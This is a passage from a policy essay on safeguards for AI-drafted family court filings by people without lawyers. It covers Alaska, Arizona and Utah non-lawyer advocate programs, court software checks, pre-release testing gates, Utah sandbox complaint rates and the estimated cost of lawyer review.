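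Alaska's community justice workers include shelter staff, tribal employees, students and retirees. Alaska Legal Services Corporation, the state's main legal aid organization, trains and supervises them under a rule the state supreme court adopted in 2022. The Alaska Bar Rules' *Waiver to Engage in the Limited Practice of Law for Non-Lawyers* requires them to study the law and procedure for their kind of case, as well as professional conduct, including confidentiality and honesty toward the court. Clients must give informed consent (Stanford's Rhode Center, 2024).

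Alaska Legal Services Corporation's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that 34 of these workers handled 819 cases in 2025. Most of the evidence about their work concerns food benefits. Burnett, Sandefur and Teufel (2025), in *Analysis of the Social and Economic Impact of the Alaska Community Justice Worker Program*, examined records from December 2021 to March 2025. They counted 180 completed wills and more than 1,400 food benefit cases, 73% of which ended with documented payments to the client. The legal aid organization paid for this research. The results are encouraging, but a benefits applicant has no opponent who will question them under oath about the application.

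Protective order work is newer. Frontline Justice's *Community Justice Workers Expand Legal Access in Alaska* reports that the Alaska Bar Association has approved five workers to assist clients in these cases. Alaska Legal Services Corporation's *Free Legal Training* (2026) describes a course for staff at domestic violence shelters that takes about three hours a week for ten weeks and ends with an in-person mock trial. Two of the ten weeks cover drafting petitions, including how to identify "legally sufficient facts". Another covers building a timeline and gathering reports and witness statements. Those who finish may represent survivors at hearings. About thirty hours is a small part of a legal education, but the course covers only one kind of case, and it teaches drawing out facts and checking them against evidence, the two tasks that software does worst.

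The Arizona Supreme Court's *Authorizing a Licensed Legal Advocate Pilot Program for Domestic Violence Cases* (2020) created a new type of adviser who could give victims of domestic violence legal advice on protective orders and family law. Candidates needed a bachelor's degree, at least 2,000 hours of work as a domestic violence advocate and special training at the University of Arizona's law school. In a separate pilot, the court's *Authorizing a Legal Document Preparer Pilot Program for Domestic Violence Cases* (2020) let shelter employees help victims fill in court forms for free.

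The advice program started with two advocates in April 2021. Innovation for Justice, the university program that developed it, reports that it was training eight more in the spring of 2024, plus one who would also handle housing cases. By then, the state supreme court had authorized the program statewide and widened eligibility. The entry requirements may have contributed to the slow start, since few people have both a degree and a year's full-time experience in a shelter.

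Utah's licensed paralegal practitioners come closest to replacing a lawyer's review. The state's practice rule, reproduced in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), lets them work on custody, support, divorce and abuse by a partner or household member. They can interview the client, advise on which form to use, prepare supporting documents, negotiate a settlement, and sign, file and serve the papers. Because they sign, the client isn't the only person answerable for the draft. At a hearing, they may sit with the client and answer factual questions but may not argue the case.

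It is hard to establish how often these advocates make mistakes. Alaska Legal Services Corporation must send the state supreme court quarterly reports on clients, outcomes, complaints and terminated workers, according to Pro Bono Institute's *Community Justice Worker Model in Alaska*. But neither its annual review nor the brief by Burnett and colleagues includes complaint figures. In early 2024, the Rhode Center reported that clients considered every case so far a success, but cautioned that it was too early to judge the program. Client satisfaction is weak evidence because a petitioner can be happy with a request that leaves out her strongest fact.

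There also seem to be no published results for protective order cases these advocates handled. The nearest evidence is still the King County audit, which found a correlation between having an advocate's help and getting a full order.

Delaware, Hawaii and the District of Columbia have adopted versions of the community justice worker model, according to Law360's *'Community Justice' Plan Aims To Meet DC Legal Needs*. In July 2025, the conference of state chief justices encouraged its members to consider whether these workers could help, according to Law360's *3 Questions To Guide Research On Justice Worker Movement*.

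### What the court can catch

Courts receive every filing, so their checks also cover papers written with general chatbots. Clerks can compare a paper with a list of requirements before accepting it, but this does little for filers who aren't told what is wrong. In Philadelphia, people who made mistakes in divorce papers sometimes heard nothing. A useful rejection would name the defect, explain how to fix it and, where the law allows, keep the original filing date.

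If the court lets people correct defective papers, such as Marcus's vague motion, they can fix many drafting errors. But amending a paper doesn't erase what Marcus has already sworn, so permission to amend helps much more with missing dates than with false ones.

Courts could also run their own software checks. Stanford researchers and the Los Angeles Superior Court have been developing a program that checks default judgments for legal errors. Courts enter these judgments when the defendant doesn't respond or appear. The program could catch up to 10% of problematic judgments, a major improvement on manual review, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025). A second tool would direct self-represented litigants to suitable help. David Engstrom, the law professor behind the project, wants courts to run such tools instead of leaving them to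 private companies, but says most courts have limited technical capacity.

A family court version could look up every citation in a proposed order before a judge signs it. That would have exposed the fictitious cases in the Georgia divorce. It could also flag a custody petition whose list of addresses suggests the case belongs in another state. Suggesting better facts would be riskier, because the court has to stay neutral between the parents. A check that both sides can use and that only lists required items left blank should avoid that problem.

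Judges can ask about missing facts. Open questions, such as "What happened on Saturday?", don't favor either side. But these questions come late, and in many courts a judge decides on a temporary order without speaking to the petitioner. Some of the Kentucky petitioners whose accounts judges found insufficient may have had more to tell. Courts could require a short call with the petitioner before a judge denies a request for that reason. The call would take a few minutes, and only cases heading for denial would need one.

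### Testing a tool before release

Stanford's teaching team gave its students five "gates" that a legal aid tool should pass before a pilot, and each student team adapted them to its own project. The last column below applies them to an imagined protective order tool.

| Gate | Stanford's question | What a protective order tool would need |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and accuracy | Does it get the right answer? | Lawyers count every lost or invented fact in test drafts |
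| Usability and equity | Can the people it is for finish the task? | Petitioners who read poorly or speak little English finish on a phone |
| Human oversight and safety | Does a person control every decision that could harm someone? | An advocate takes over when danger appears, and the program never blocks a filing |
| Adoption and change management | Can the organization staff it? | Someone is on duty to answer those calls |
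| Sustainability and maintenance | Will it stay accurate after its builders leave? | Someone updates it whenever the state revises its form |

Hagan and Al Haider think most organizations could use the first three gates to decide whether to try a tool on real cases, and leave the other two until they want to make it permanent. That sequence seems wrong for protective orders, because even in a pilot, a safety trigger is useless if nobody is on duty to respond.

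The gates call for known error rates but don't set a maximum, and small tests can't establish a low one. If a tool makes no serious error in n independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A hundred clean drafts are compatible with a serious error in 3% of cases, and it would take about 300 to lower that limit to 1%. Lauritsen and Westermann's test had only five drafts per document. The approximation breaks down for so few drafts, and the exact limit is 45%, so the test's perfect scores don't rule out very frequent failure.

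The test cases also have to resemble real ones. Many of the Stanford teams tested their tools on made-up users and found those users too generic to stand in for real people. Lou and Shin therefore want legal benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, to include the disorganized accounts that people without lawyers give.

Daniel Ho, Neel Guha and their coauthors consider who should run such tests in a paper that Stanford HAI summarizes. They argue that developers, law firms, academics and public bodies face different incentives and limits, which helps explain why so little is known about legal AI's error rates. With plenty of money, a neutral public body could do the testing, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, already does for facial recognition. If funding is limited, testers should concentrate on areas where the results would help most,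 such as child custody.

A custody benchmark could combine these ideas. An actor would play a parent from a fact sheet, tell the story badly and reveal certain facts only when asked. The score would be the share of decisive facts that the draft included, and invented facts would be counted separately. A chatbot that never asked about an existing court order would lose points however well it wrote. Public benchmarks matter most for general chatbots, because no court or legal aid group decides whether to release them.

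### Watching a tool after release

The longest record of monitoring new legal services comes from Utah's regulatory sandbox. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports that approved companies had provided 76,216 services by January 2024 and that customers had made 14 complaints. Nine involved a defined harm, such as a wrong legal result or the loss of a right the customer could have used. Auditors also examined three companies and found no substantial harm.

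IAALS, the University of Denver research institute that published the *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, gives the complaint rate as less than 0.01%. The counts give a rate of 0.018%, or one complaint in 5,444 services, and one harm-related complaint in 8,468. Both rates are very low, and IAALS takes them as a sign that the sandbox delivers services safely at scale. IAALS also developed the model on which Utah largely based the sandbox, so it is not a disinterested judge.

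These rates are weak evidence about AI drafting in family court. Lawyers, their employees, and form software with a lawyer's involvement delivered 79% of the services, and a lawyer had some involvement in the rest. Marriage and family work ranked only sixth among the service areas from October 2022. The one company approved to work with little or no lawyer involvement never launched. Customers also can't complain about errors they don't notice, and a woman whose petition omitted the choking may think the judge didn't believe her.

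A working group of Utah's supreme court was more cautious than IAALS in a draft report of August 2026. It noted that nobody collects comparable complaint data for ordinary lawyers and that little can be learned from an absence of data. The sandbox had two full-time staff and a volunteer board to vet applicants, while the state's separate AI policy office has five staff and has overseen only three companies since May 2024. According to the Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026), that office sets safeguards and reporting duties case by case, sends complaints to consumer protection officials and can end an agreement if a company breaks its terms.

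A family court tool needs monitoring that doesn't depend on complaints. Its operator could call a random sample of users after their hearings and ask which facts came up that were missing from the petition. A lawyer could then compare each user's stored answers with the draft to tell whether the interview left out a question or the model left out the answer. Callers would need to be careful, because the other parent might pick up the phone.

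Liability gives suppliers a reason to do this work. But the Utah working group doubts that self-represented litigants could afford to sue. A speaker also told the group that many AI tools have broad liability waivers that may conflict with state consumer protection laws. A court that commissions a tool could require the supplier to carry insurance and keep the records a user would need to prove an error. Compensation could then pay for a lawyer to reopen the case, if that is still possible.

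### Does every draft need a lawyer?

The strongest evidence for requiring review by a lawyer, or at least a trained person, comes from the Stanford team that redesigned its eviction tool for trained staff. The team concluded that a frightened tenant can't recognize a false citation or tell whether her declaration meets the burden of proof. Family cases also put the accused parent at risk, who never agreed to rely on the tool.

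Under a three-year pilot policy, Colorado's regulators won't prosecute suppliers of legal technology for unauthorized practice of law if the suppliers meet conditions that include lawyer supervision or quality-assurance oversight. The policy excludes matters involving safety or "custodial decisions", which appears to leave out protective orders and custody papers.

The argument against requiring lawyers is that such a rule leaves most people with no help. Burnett and colleagues report that less than 10% of low-income Americans' civil legal problems get enough legal help. *Rights Without Remedies*, which argues for community justice workers in family law, describes a mother called Maya who had to cope without help from the system. A trained worker could have helped her with the forms and her statement, and she and her son might then have left safely. Her case supports help from people who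 aren't lawyers, but it doesn't show that software alone would have been enough.

Utah's working group proposes to exempt AI tools from the ban on unlicensed practice of law if they display clear warnings, including that conversations with them aren't confidential. Its draft leaves open whether to require a lawyer's involvement, as Colorado does, or only warnings, as Texas does.

Stanford's eviction team argued that a tool's impact should be measured by whether it is better than nothing, but that this is the wrong standard for deciding whether to release it. In its view, if the makers can predict that users will trust a bad draft, users' lack of alternatives doesn't excuse releasing the tool unsupervised. That is persuasive advice for a legal aid group but less convincing as a rule for a whole state, because parents who can't get the supervised tool will use a general chatbot that nobody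 supervises.

The disagreement depends partly on how much lawyer time a review would take, which can be roughly estimated. If each of Colorado's 31,415 domestic relations cases in a year had two parties, about 47,750 people (76%) had no lawyer. Spending half an hour on each person's papers would take roughly 23,900 hours, or about 16 lawyers each reviewing for 1,500 hours a year. Alaska Legal Services Corporation values its staff's 22,021 hours of casework in 2025 at $6.4 million, or about $290 an hour. At that rate, the reviews would cost Colorado about $7 million a year.

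That is less than "a lawyer for everyone" suggests, but it covers only one paper per person. Three papers each would take 48 lawyers and about $21 million. The estimate also leaves out restraining orders, interpreters and missed appointments, and a lawyer can't knowingly advise both parents in the same dispute. If software and trained advocates handled the routine drafts and sent one in five to a lawyer, spending an hour on each of those would take six or seven lawyers. This looks like the best compromise if the software can pick out the drafts that need a lawyer, which nobody has shown yet.

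### Matching safeguards to the three filings

How much checking a draft needs depends on how much harm an error can do and whether anyone can still correct it. Stanford's teams similarly concluded that a tool can work fast where a competent reviewer will catch its mistakes in time, but should be slow and careful where a mistake is final.

| Filing | Errors that are hard to undo | Errors that are easier to fix | Safeguards to insist on |
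|---|---|---|---|
| Protective order request | The abuser reads the draft, or the sworn account omits the worst incident | A missing signature or an unticked box | Safety questions first, neutral questions about the facts, an advocate's call, and no block on filing |
| Custody petition | An order from a court without power to make it, or an exaggeration under oath | A vague parenting schedule | A fixed-rule check of addresses and existing orders, a source for every claim about the other parent, and a short legal review |
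| Enforcement motion | A sworn violation that never happened, or jail over a wrong sum | A missing date or page reference | A calculator, the official payment record, a question about each date, and a lawyer if anyone could go to jail |

Protective order cases carry the greatest risk of harm and leave the least time for review. Making Elena wait three days for a reviewer could be more dangerous than filing an imperfect petition. She should use the neutral questions to file on Monday, and speak to an advocate that day if one is free. If not, the advocate can go through her account with her before Daniel is served. If the court allows it, she can then add a supplementary statement, and he will receive everything at once. A correction she makes within days is also easier to explain than a fact that first comes up at the hearing.

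A half-hour legal review is most practical for a custody petition, which can usually wait for an appointment. The lawyer should spend the time on the choice of state, existing orders, any history of violence and what the petition claims about the other parent, not on grammar. An emergency motion like the one for Leo can't wait, so it needs the same quick treatment as a protective order request.

Software can do most of the checking on enforcement papers because they depend so much on dates and sums. Marcus doesn't need a lawyer to list two missed weekends and ask for two others in return. If he asks the court to jail the mother, the stakes change for both of them, and a person should review the motion before he files it. She needs help at least as much as he does, because she has to explain herself under threat of jail.
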